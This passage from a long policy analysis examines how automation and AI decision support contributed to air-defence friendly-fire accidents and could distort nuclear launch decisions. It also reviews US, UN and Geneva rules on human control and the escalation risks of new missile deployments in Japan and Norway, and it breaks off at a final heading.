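Tighter human control can also lead to missed attacks. After the F/A-18 accident, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a crew to get permission, so in Hawley's view this effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more missiles that would have tested the decision. Hawley still thinks defending against a large missile attack requires a high level of automation, because operators approving each shot could be overwhelmed.

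### Iran Air flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had tracked the aircraft correctly. According to CSET, the system's data showed a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft and believed they were under attack.

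The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, USS Stark, the year before. The crew therefore had reasons to expect a hostile aircraft, and seems to have interpreted the data to fit that expectation.

Aegis showed altitude as a number on a small screen, so an operator had to compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. An arrow on the main screen could have made the mistake easier to notice. "Human error" is an accurate description of the accident, but it leaves out the display's design.

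This accident is a good argument for giving software more influence. A program could have compared the crew's spoken report with the recorded altitudes and warned that they conflicted, or required another check before firing at an aircraft with a civilian transponder code. An operator who distrusts machines might have ignored the warning.

### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752

On 8 January 2020 an air defence unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian airliner shortly after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation.

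Iran's civil aviation authority said in its 2021 final report that the unit had moved its launcher and failed to realign the system with north, which put its bearings off by more than 100 degrees. The airliner therefore seemed to be approaching from a direction where no departing flight should have been. The operator reported the target, but his message did not reach the command centre, and he fired without the required permission. Canada and Ukraine criticized the report for leaving important questions unanswered, and outsiders could not check much of its evidence.

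According to the official account, a human setup error produced false data, and the operator then skipped the step that might have exposed it. His screen showed no obvious sign of the misalignment. Comparing the bearings with the position of any known airliner would have revealed it, because they were all off by the same amount. That check needs only simple arithmetic and could run automatically each time a unit moves.

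### Patriot and Aegis compared

The US Army and Navy use similar technology in different ways. CSET compares the two to show how an organization can make automation bias more or less likely.

| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Can fire without human input | Yes | Yes |
| Usual practice | Automatic mode was the default in 2002 guidance | Several sailors help identify a track |
| Message in training | React quickly and trust the system | Equipment can fail, and the crew is responsible |
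| Main error in the accidents CSET describes | Crews accepted a wrong classification | Crew misread correct data |

CSET's comparison of ships and land batteries is convincing evidence that training and doctrine influence which mistakes a crew makes. It is weaker evidence about which approach is safer, because it covers only a few accidents, the two face different threats, and CSET doesn't calculate accident rates.

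The Navy's scepticism also had limits. A 1991 training manual quoted by CSET warns that IFF equipment may not be working properly, but it also tells crews to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and they can't get the correct reply. A crew that knew the equipment might be faulty could therefore still treat a missing reply as a sign of an attack.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

That weakness reappeared in the Red Sea in December 2024. The cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also uses Aegis, shot down an F/A-18 based on the aircraft carrier the cruiser was protecting. The crew had mistaken the jet for an anti-ship missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni armed group then attacking ships in the area. Both aviators ejected and survived. A second missile fired by the cruiser passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another F/A-18, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down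 A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

The Navy's investigation found that the ship's IFF system failed intermittently and that the data link that shared the positions of friendly aircraft had gone down for about three hours that evening. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land. The sailors on duty didn't know that the IFF was not working. Seck reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that they tagged the two jets as "unknown" and thought that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The carrier group did not order a halt for almost five minutes after the first sign of friendly fire.

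Investigators nevertheless blamed the captain's decision, which they judged wrong given all the information available to him. They also found that he had lost his understanding of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, which gave the crews little chance to practise together.

Navy officials said the IFF software problem also affected other ships. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. A fault like this is particularly dangerous because a crew tends to interpret missing data as information about the aircraft. A large warning that read "IFF not working" might have helped more than a better classification of the jets.

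### The F-15s over Kuwait, 2026

Another case occurred during the Iran war, and its cause is still unclear. Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on the night of 1 March 2026, US time, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones.

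Some commentators quickly connected the incident with AI, as in New Lines' *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI*. But the Wall Street Journal reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired the missiles, according to TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*. If so, a fighter pilot made the mistake, and automated ground-based air defence may have had little to do with it. The damage to one aircraft is consistent with a missile hit from behind, though neither government had confirmed the weapon when Air Data News published *F-15 fighter jet crashed over Kuwait under unclear circumstances*.

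In September, Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that figures compiled by the Congressional Research Service list the loss of three US F-15Es as friendly fire. That classification does not show whether software contributed, so the case is not evidence for or against automation until investigators publish a cause.

### Would a trained model have done better?

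A trained model might have prevented the Tornado accident. With enough recordings, it could have learned to distinguish a descending jet from an anti-radiation missile more reliably than a broad written rule did. There would be plenty of recordings of friendly aircraft, but far fewer of real attacks on Patriot batteries.

Better classification would have helped less in the other cases. At Tehran, according to the official account, the system's bearings were wrong before it classified anything. On the Vincennes, the data were already correct. On the Gettysburg, a model that relied on IFF replies could have made the same mistake as the crew, unless its developers had trained it to account for a broken receiver.

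A trained model would also make an accident harder to investigate. The British inquiry could read the Patriot's criteria and see that they were too broad. With a neural network, investigators would have to rerun the recorded track, varying the speed and altitude to see which changes altered the result. This would show them how the model behaved near that one track, but they would need many more tests to find other ordinary flight paths it might mistake for a missile.

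## Whether a human decision-maker can catch the error

In most of the air defence accidents, someone could have prevented the launch. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado and the captain of the Gettysburg could both have held fire. A promise to keep a human in the loop guarantees little more than that someone will be able to prevent a launch.

To catch a machine's error, a person needs time to look, information from outside the machine, an understanding of how it fails, and the authority to act on a doubt. The system should also default to doing nothing irreversible while the person is deciding.

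| What the person needs | A case in which it was missing |
|---|---|
| Time | The crew that fired at the Tornado had about one minute |
| Independent information | Near Karbala, two batteries with the same kind of radar and software made the same mistake |
| Understanding | Sailors on the Gettysburg did not know that their IFF had failed |
| Authority | An analyst noticed the changes at the Minab site in 2019 but could not correct the target database |
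| Safe default | By Hawley's account, a Patriot launcher near Karbala fired as soon as its crew made it ready |

The first four conditions must all be present at the same time. If each were present 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all four would be present only about 66 percent of the time. In practice they tend to be missing together, because a crew that is short of time also consults fewer sources and has less chance to ask a superior.

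If the decision-maker doesn't recognize the error, the outcome depends on what the system does by default. A missile crew that receives no order does not launch, so a commander who hesitates out of confusion still prevents a mistaken launch. But in automatic mode, Patriot fires unless its operator intervenes. Waiting is dangerous if the attack is real, and a nuclear-armed government can safely wait only if enough of its weapons would survive. Submarines hidden at sea may therefore help an officer who doubts a warning more than a better display would.

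### The minutes available

A government that fires a conventional missile at a fixed site usually has time to check the target. Planners could have waited a day for a new image of the school in Minab. Leaders are mostly short of time when they believe missiles are coming, especially if they want to launch their own missiles before losing them in the attack.

The table subtracts the time needed for the steps before and after a leader's decision from the missile's flight time. The times for these steps are rough assumptions, since governments keep the real figures secret. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to reach its target. A ballistic missile on an efficient path takes about √(2*R*/*g*) seconds to travel *R* metres, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity in metres per second squared. For 1,800 km, roughly the range of the Pershing II missiles that the United States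 deployed in West Germany in 1983, this gives about 10 minutes.

A cruise missile is slower but can stay hidden for most of its flight. If it flies 50 metres above flat ground, a radar on a 30-metre mast can first detect it from about 52 km away, because the Earth's curvature blocks the radar's line of sight beyond that. At 245 metres a second, the missile covers that distance in three and a half minutes. Aircraft with radar could detect it earlier.

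| Minutes | Intercontinental missile | Ballistic missile from 1,800 km | Low-flying cruise missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch to impact (for the cruise missile, first sighting to impact) | 30 | 10 | 3.5 |
| Detection | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Assessment | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reaching and briefing the leader | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Sending the order and launching | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Left for the decision | 14 | −6 | −10.5 |

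A negative number means that even a leader who decided instantly could not launch before the first impact. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs about having six minutes to decide how to respond to "a blip on a radar scope". He was thinking of Soviet submarines off the American east coast.

Fourteen minutes is enough for some checks. In November 1979, comparing the displays with satellite and radar data exposed the false attack in about six minutes. Ground radars can also confirm or contradict the satellite data perhaps 10 to 15 minutes into an intercontinental flight. On the table's assumptions, the decision is due by minute 24, so the leader could wait for the radar data.

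AI could give the leader more time to decide. If software cut the assessment to one minute and the briefing to two, the leader would have 19 minutes instead of 14. The time left would still be minus one minute for the ballistic missile from 1,800 km and minus five and a half minutes for the cruise missile. The extra time is most useful against distant missiles, where the leader already had some time. For near missiles, the human decision would be the only large step left to remove.

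The deadline for a launch decision is partly a government's choice. A few nearby missiles can't destroy a whole nuclear arsenal, and a government that can retaliate after an attack doesn't have to decide before the first impact. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes a declaration in which Nobel laureates call on nuclear-armed states to "increase decision-making timelines" for judging whether information is reliable. Changing launch plans to allow more time would help against human, mechanical and AI errors, and would help more than faster software.

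### A valid order built on a false picture

Most of the people who handle a nuclear launch order check only whether it is authentic. In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, and nobody else has to agree. Codes sent with the order let the crew confirm that it comes from an authorized source, but contain nothing about the reasons for it. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him.

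Someone therefore has to discover that a warning is false before the order goes out. After that, Fersen's officer, who has an authentic order, has no good way to discover that it is based on an error. The president and the few advisers on the call are the last people with a realistic chance of catching the error, and they see only the information others have selected for them.

In *AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), a set of slides for a Pugwash conference, the Stanford technology and security researcher Herbert Lin asks what would follow if the president "is being informed only by screens driven by GPT". He also asks what the phrase "in the loop" covers. Governments clearly mean it to cover the launch decision, but it is less clear whether a person must also assess the early warning data or make the recommendations.

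Suppose a leader sees a satellite warning, an intelligence summary saying that the enemy is dispersing its missiles, and a display that puts the probability of an attack at 95 percent. If the summary contains a chatbot's error and the display's software used the summary as an input, the only real evidence of an attack is one doubtful satellite signal, though the leader appears to have three pieces of evidence. He could approve a launch order, the codes would match, and the crew would carry it out, even with a human in the loop at every step.

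AI is already part of the work that leads up to a nuclear launch decision. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech, Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball quotes the head of Strategic Command as saying in March that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to the command's mission and help it interpret vast streams of data. The quotation doesn't identify the data, and much of that work may be far removed from any launch. Kimball worries that the speed of AI may weaken human oversight of both the key decisions and the plans behind them. Planners prepare nuclear options long before a crisis and have months to find an error in one, but a president choosing from a short list of those options has only minutes and no reason to suspect an error.

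AI summaries could also help a leader. Agahi expects that software could combine several sources into a clearer account of the threat, but warns that the software's assessments may leave out important information or uncertainties. The conference paper *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026) argues that AI decision support may systematically push leaders toward aggression, partly by speeding up decisions to use force. Its abstract calls the evidence suggestive, and nobody can observe how a real leader would use such a tool in a nuclear crisis.

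A leader's judgment would still be impaired without the AI. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, has long argued that people's feelings do not rise in proportion to the number of lives at stake. His website presents AI's deceptions and those of the human mind as a combined danger. In *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, Slovic (2026) concludes that governments should reduce the likelihood of nuclear use now while working toward abolition. A human check is worth having, but an exhausted leader who has just heard that missiles are coming is poorly suited to finding software errors.

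The Nobel laureates also want at least two people to take part in any decision to use nuclear force. This would protect against one person's panic or bad judgement. The second person would help most against a false picture of events if they had spoken to a radar crew and had not seen the AI summary.

### The case for an automated response

If people can't decide in time, a government could let a machine respond. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed this for the United States in 2019. They argued that hypersonic and stealthy cruise missiles were shortening the response time so much that the country might need an AI-based system to detect an attack and direct U.S. forces according to responses chosen in advance.

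The negative numbers in the table are a fairly good measure of their problem. Their proposal also keeps a kind of human decision, since leaders would choose the responses beforehand, with months to think instead of minutes. An enemy would also have less reason to try to kill the president if doing so couldn't prevent retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz say such a system is meant to deter nuclear attacks on Washington.

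The Soviet Perimeter system, usually cited as the precedent, worked differently. According to accounts that former Soviet officers gave after the Cold War, the leadership first had to switch it on in a crisis. It then checked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as light, radiation and shaking ground, and for whether the General Staff could still communicate. If it detected explosions and the General Staff was silent, officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles.

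Perimeter therefore kept people in the loop, at least in these accounts, and it waited for explosions, whereas Lowther and McGiffin's system would react to a detected attack. A reflection from a cloud could produce a false warning, but not the ground tremors of a nuclear explosion. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, argued that it made a hasty launch less likely because a leader who doubted a warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. The best argument for such a system is that it slows the decision down.

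An automatic response to a warning is much riskier. Suppose a system launches whenever both sensors report an attack, with the invented false-alarm rates from the discussion of missile warning. If the sensors are independent, both are wrong on one day in a million, and the chance of a mistaken launch over 30 years is about 1 percent. If a tenth of the false alarms have a shared cause, both are wrong on one day in 10,000, and the chance rises to about 67 percent. Even a fairly unreliable human check is valuable when the alternative is to launch on every warning. A person who caught 90 percent of the false warnings would lower the chance to about 10 percent, and one who caught 99 percent would lower it to about 1 percent.

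Choosing a response in advance doesn't help anyone catch a false warning, because nobody can know beforehand whether a future warning will be true. Governments also have other ways to retaliate after losing their leaders. Each British prime minister writes letters telling the commanders of the country's nuclear submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. An officer could still misjudge the situation, but the letters don't depend on a sensor, and the submarine can wait for days.

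A more troubling reason to automate is that it might make threats more effective. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in an experiment with British members of parliament and the general public. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening to attack NATO countries, including the United Kingdom, with nuclear weapons if they came to Estonia's aid. They found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when it relied on automation. Such a threat is normally hard to believe because carrying it out would invite nuclear retaliation, but if nobody can stop the machine, the leader can no longer call off the attack for that reason.

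Schwartz and Horowitz warn that automated launch is incredibly dangerous. Their respondents also had an easier task than a real government would, because they could take the scenario's automation as given. NATO would have to find out whether the system existed, whether it was switched on, and whether Moscow had kept a secret way to turn it off. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret during the Cold War, so it could hardly have frightened anyone then.

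The experiment nevertheless weakens the argument that no sane government would hand a launch decision to software. A government that mainly wants to frighten its opponents could see the lack of a human check as an advantage, even though it would leave no one able to correct a false alarm.

### What American rules cover

Strategic Command's promise of human involvement, which Vox also quotes, covers every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch itself, and might include an intelligence summary that changes how the president interprets a warning. But the policy does not define "critical", and an officer who reads an AI summary aloud could count as the human involved.

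In the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That principle covers only what happens after the president decides. A bill introduced in 2023 would have banned spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not pass before that Congress ended.

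For conventional weapons, the main American rule is the Pentagon's directive 3000.09. The 2023 edition requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review most weapons that can select and attack targets on their own, once before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

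The directive applies to long-range conventional missiles, but mostly to their behaviour after launch. A standard Tomahawk flying to coordinates that a person has approved raises no problem under the directive, even if the coordinates come from an outdated file. The directive's main tests also do not cover Maven's errors, because Maven is not a weapon. According to Admiral Cooper, people made the final decisions at Minab, which would have satisfied the requirement for human judgement.

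### What governments have agreed

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their commitment does not cover the steps that inform that decision. It is a political statement that neither defines control nor provides a way to verify it. France and the United Kingdom have used broader wording, similar to the United States' own, that covers all actions "critical to informing and executing" their decisions.

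The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 2025) is the most detailed international text on the subject and includes both formulas. Its preamble warns of hallucinations, automation bias and "shortened action and response windows". The resolution demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that such systems will not start a decision to use nuclear weapons on their own.

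The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States, Russia, France, the United Kingdom, Israel and North Korea voted against it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the Assembly's disarmament committee had approved it a month earlier by 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions.

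*Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that no nuclear-weapon state voted for the resolution. China must therefore have abstained. The British and French votes are especially striking because the resolution cites their own policy with approval. They may have objected to its demand for oversight of whole systems, which goes further than a promise about decisions. RSIS thinks the resolution is mainly useful as a platform for further talks.

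The resolution isn't legally binding, but it put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. During that session, India told the disarmament committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). This wording is close to Biden and Xi's, and it also leaves out warning software.

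A separate series of resolutions covers military AI in general. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* reports that in 2024 the committee asked for governments' views on areas other than autonomous weapons. Those areas could include intelligence analysis and warning. Only Russia and North Korea voted against the 2024 resolution, but the United States had joined the opponents by the time the Assembly adopted the 2025 text by 167 votes to 5. The 2025 text led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026, which Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, calls the first gathering of its kind under UN auspices. Such talks can help governments understand each other's systems, but they don't require anyone to test a model.

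### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The negotiations closest to a treaty, held under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, concern lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. In September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but did not decide whether it should be binding.

The convention's review conference in November gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, which 163 states had supported in a General Assembly committee the month before. The Red Cross wants a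 ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with limits on the rest.

Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a rule. The main missile powers therefore seem unlikely to accept a binding rule by 2028, though Nakamitsu says it is still possible.

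Even a strong instrument would cover only part of the problem. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the definition depends on what a weapon does after somebody activates it. An anti-ship missile that chooses among several ships and the airfield weapon that NATO asked for might both qualify. A missile flying to fixed coordinates would not, nor would software that proposes targets or identifies a missile launch, because it doesn't attack anything. Nuclear weapons are outside the convention.

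Humanitarian law already covers conventional missiles, whatever software they use. Armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions. These duties applied at Minab, where better compliance would have helped more than a new rule on autonomy.

| Rule | Legal force | Nuclear launch decision | Warning and intelligence software | Conventional long-range missiles |
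|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear policy | Policy | Yes | If "critical to informing" the president | No |
| US defence act, fiscal year 2025 | Statement of policy in law | Carrying it out | Barely | No |
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding within the Pentagon | Not its main subject | No | Yes |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Political statement | Yes | No | No |
| Resolution 80/23 | Not binding | Yes | As part of nuclear command systems | No |
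| Geneva text | Undecided | No | No | Only if they select targets |
| Humanitarian law | Binding | Yes, though states dispute how | Through the duty to take precautions | Yes |

Agreement is widest on the launch decision, which no government is known to have given to a trained model. Armed forces are instead introducing AI into warning, intelligence and target selection, where the rules are vague or missing. A conventional missile unit could follow every rule on autonomous weapons and still mislead a president by feeding mistaken AI assessments into nuclear warning.

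### Fail-safe reviews

Requiring humans to make the decisions doesn't establish whether they can catch an error. The Nuclear Threat Initiative therefore wants governments to examine the systems themselves through fail-safe reviews, which it defines as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews that make nuclear and related systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use.

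A commission under former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick reviewed American nuclear safeguards in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another review in the defence act for fiscal year 2022. The Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that AI undermines the assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. It also notes that the people who build advanced AI models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI.

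A useful review would trace every model whose output could reach a nuclear conference, including models that belong to conventional forces. It could check whether officers still receive the original sensor data and whether two apparently separate assessments share a source. It could also test the human check by inserting false reports into exercises on separate equipment and timing how long staff take to object. If they take nine minutes and the plan allows six, the check is too slow, and a promise of human control would not have revealed this.

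Reviews have weaknesses too. The military controls access to its secrets, so the reviewers depend on its cooperation. Contractors may update a model several times between reviews, so some checks would have to be part of every update. A government would also struggle to convince an adversary that its review was honest, because the details that would convince the adversary would also help an attacker. Each side could still publish which tasks it forbids AI to perform and how often independent experts inspect its systems.

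## How a missile error could become a nuclear crisis

Fail-safe reviews can only improve the checks of the government that orders them. If those checks fail and a missile launches, the last people who can prevent a war are the adversary's officers and leaders. They know nothing about the target file or the software that produced it, and have to work out what happened from their sensor data.

### One missile on the other side's radar

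Suppose an American missile unit launches a cruise missile at a building its database lists as barracks, and the building is really a Russian or Chinese nuclear command post. Or suppose a crew fires a missile by accident in peacetime, as India did with its BrahMos. The officers who detect the missile need to know where it is going, whether others are following, and what warhead it carries.

Early-warning sensors can provide only some of the facts about an incoming missile. A ballistic missile follows a predictable arc once its engine has burned out, so a computer can soon estimate where it will land. Tracking of this kind resolved the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995. A cruise missile can turn at any time, so its heading is weak evidence of its target. Radar can count the missiles in view but not those still below the horizon, and it can't identify what kind of warhead a missile carries.

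A government starting a nuclear war would be unlikely to fire only one missile, so a lone missile in peacetime looks odd. On 15 November 2022, during a Russian bombardment of Ukraine, a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. An American intelligence official told the Associated Press that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland. NATO governments waited, and by the next day they thought it was probably a stray Ukrainian air defence missile.

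In a war, an adversary would already expect attacks and would have no reason to think that one wrongly aimed missile among many was a mistake. Errors in AI-assisted targeting mostly happen in war, because armed forces use software such as Maven to plan large numbers of strikes. The other side would therefore find these errors harder to recognize than an accidental launch in peacetime.

### Warhead ambiguity

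China's DF-26 is the standard example of a dual-capable missile, one that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional payload. Popular Science's *China's ambiguous missile strategy is risky* gives its range as roughly 4,000 km and its payload as 1,200 to 1,800 kg. The article also quotes evidence from Acton's *Is It a Nuke?* (2020) that at least one Chinese brigade appears to prepare for both roles.

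An adversary can misjudge a missile's warhead before anyone fires. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton imagines a war in which China moves conventional DF-26s into the field and American intelligence mistakes them for nuclear ones. Washington would then believe that China had seriously escalated the war by deploying nuclear weapons. Mistaking nuclear missiles for conventional ones is also dangerous. The Diplomat (2020) points out that an attack on any DF-26 launcher would amount to nuclear counterforce, an attack on the enemy's nuclear weapons, because any of the launchers could be used in Chinese nuclear retaliation.

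American satellites would detect the launch of a DF-26, but planners would not know which warhead it carried and might reason that it could be nuclear. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but The Diplomat doubts that this would much affect American assumptions, since many officials already distrust the promise. According to a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2019), it is difficult to know whether the adversary would respond at once with nuclear weapons or wait for the explosion to show what the missile carried.

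China could reduce the confusion by basing the two versions separately, but an enemy who can't tell which launchers are nuclear has to be careful about attacking any of them. The Diplomat therefore calls the ambiguity a feature of the missile. An AI targeting error would do the most harm here, because the protection depends on the enemy knowing they might hit a nuclear weapon. If the enemy's software labels a launcher "conventional" with high confidence, they lose that caution even if the label is wrong.

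Recent wars suggest that governments don't automatically assume a missile launch is the start of a nuclear war. Russia has fired many dual-capable missiles at Ukraine, including the new Oreshnik in November 2024, and no nuclear-armed government made that assumption. But Russia warned Washington shortly before the Oreshnik launch, and the missiles were not flying towards a nuclear-armed country, so other governments could wait for the impact at little risk to themselves.

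The American missiles at the centre of the current disputes have less ambiguous warheads than the DF-26. The United States retired its last nuclear Tomahawks more than a decade ago, so a Russian officer who identified a Tomahawk would have good reason to think it was conventional. He would have less reason to think so once the United States fields the nuclear cruise missile it is developing for its submarines.

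### Why a government might not wait

A government that waits for an incoming missile to hit will learn whether the warhead is nuclear, but it will lose whatever the missile destroys. Waiting is most dangerous if the missile might destroy nuclear weapons or kill the people who can order their use. A government that fears this may plan to launch before the first impact.

A large nuclear power has little reason to fear losing its weapons to one mistaken strike. A Typhon battery has four launchers with four missiles each. If software sent all 16 missiles to the wrong places and every one destroyed a nuclear launcher, a country with 300 launchers would still have 284. A country with 20 would have four left, so the same error threatens a small arsenal far more.

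Leaders are more vulnerable than nuclear weapons, since a few missiles could hit the main command posts. This helps explain why Russian officials talk so much about whether American missiles can reach Moscow. Conventional weapons can threaten both leaders and nuclear weapons. In Dvorkin, Topychkanov and colleagues' *Entanglement*, Russian and Chinese experts examined how non-nuclear weapons endanger nuclear forces, a subject Americans had until then debated mostly among themselves. The book's introduction says this mixing of conventional and nuclear forces is making inadvertent escalation more likely.

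An attack on nuclear forces does not always lead to nuclear retaliation. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones destroyed or damaged Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. However, the bombers are only one part of Russia's nuclear forces, and Russia could see afterwards that the drones were small and conventional. A leader with minutes to judge an incoming missile would know much less.

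### American launchers in Japan

The US Army brought its Typhon missile system to Kanoya Air Base, in southern Japan, in June 2026 and used it in exercises that ran until late September. On 3 September Russia sent Japan a formal protest note. Russia's foreign ministry demanded that the launchers be removed regardless of how long they were due to stay, according to The Insider's *Russia demands removal of U.S. Typhon missile systems from Japan* (2026). Neither Japan nor the United States has disclosed the number of launchers.

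The plan was to move the system to the American air base at Kadena, on Okinawa, by mid-October for storage. Japan Today's *U.S. Typhon missile system to be stored at Okinawa air base* reports that the defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, said the transfer was not permanent. The mayor of Kadena objected that nobody had set an end date, according to Xinhua's *Town in Japan's Okinawa protests planned storage of U.S. Typhon missile system* (2026). A commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *US Typhon turns Okinawa into missile outpost*, calls the arrangement effectively permanent and notes that the U.S. Army had earlier kept Typhon in the Philippines after an exercise.

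Straight-line distances help readers judge the complaints. News reports usually give the Tomahawk's range as about 1,600 km. The flight times below assume a speed of 880 km an hour.

| From | To | Distance | Flight time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanoya | Vladivostok | 1,310 km | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| Kadena | Vladivostok | 1,900 km | Out of range |
| Kadena | Shanghai | 820 km | 55 minutes |
| Trondheim, Norway | Moscow | 1,730 km | 2 hours, if the range allows it |

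The move to Okinawa would therefore put Vladivostok, the home of Russia's Pacific Fleet, outside the Tomahawk's usual range but leave Shanghai well within it. This gives China more reason than Russia to worry about the new location.

Japan has also fielded a missile of its own, the Type-25, which can fly about 1,000 km and reach parts of the Chinese coast. The government says it could fire such missiles once it determines that an enemy has begun an attack, even before Japan suffers any damage. The Straits Times' *Japan deploys long-range missile launcher during major drill with US* (2026) reports concern that a misjudgement could lead to a pre-emptive strike. If software wrongly reported that a Chinese attack had begun, officers could follow Japan's policy correctly and still fire first at a nuclear-armed country.

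### The launcher in Norway

In late August 2026 the US military flew a container with four launch cells to Trondheim for Operation Atlantic City, an exercise with Norwegian and British forces that ended on 4 September. Military Times' *Operation Atlantic City ushers Marines on rare trip to ... remote Arctic island* (2026) describes the cells as holding anti-air and anti-ship missiles. Kommersant, a Russian daily, identified the container as an Mk 70, which is related to the Typhon launcher and can also fire Tomahawk missiles.

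On 7 September, Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman Zakharova said that missiles in Norway could reach much of European Russia, including Moscow. She said launch sites and command posts there would become "a subject of special attention from Russia's strategic deterrence forces", which were already taking them into account when planning strikes for an armed conflict. Anews' *Moscow warns US missile deployment in Norway could be targeted* (2026) adds that public American materials don't identify which missiles, if any, came with the launcher.

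Moscow is more than 1,600 km from Trondheim but within the 1,800 km that the Russian newspaper Kommersant gives as the Tomahawk's maximum range. The complaint about Moscow therefore holds only if the missile has the longer range or is launched from closer to Russia. Kommersant is more cautious than the ministry, treating the deployment as a temporary test during an exercise and not as proof of a permanent missile base.

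"Strategic deterrence forces" include Russia's nuclear forces, but under its military doctrine Russia also uses long-range conventional weapons for deterrence, so Zakharova's statement doesn't prove that Russia has assigned nuclear weapons to these sites. Either way, an accidental launch from one of them would probably raise more suspicion than one from an ordinary base.

### The end of Russia's moratorium

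The INF Treaty would have banned both launchers in their ground-based form. After it ended in 2019, President Vladimir Putin promised that Russia would not deploy such missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. The United States and its allies rejected a reciprocal pledge, saying Russia had already deployed a banned missile, the 9M729. *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025) reports American claims of four 9M729 battalions by 2019 and open-source signs of a possible fifth.

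Russia ended the moratorium on 4 August 2025. It cited Typhon's deployment to the Philippines and Australia, and the Mk 70's earlier visits to the Danish island of Bornholm. Three days earlier, Putin had said that serial production of the Oreshnik had begun, and Belarus expected to host the missile in 2026. Each government describes its own missiles as a response to the other's. As a result, warning officers on both sides have less time to find out whether a launch was a mistake.

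### The case for the missiles

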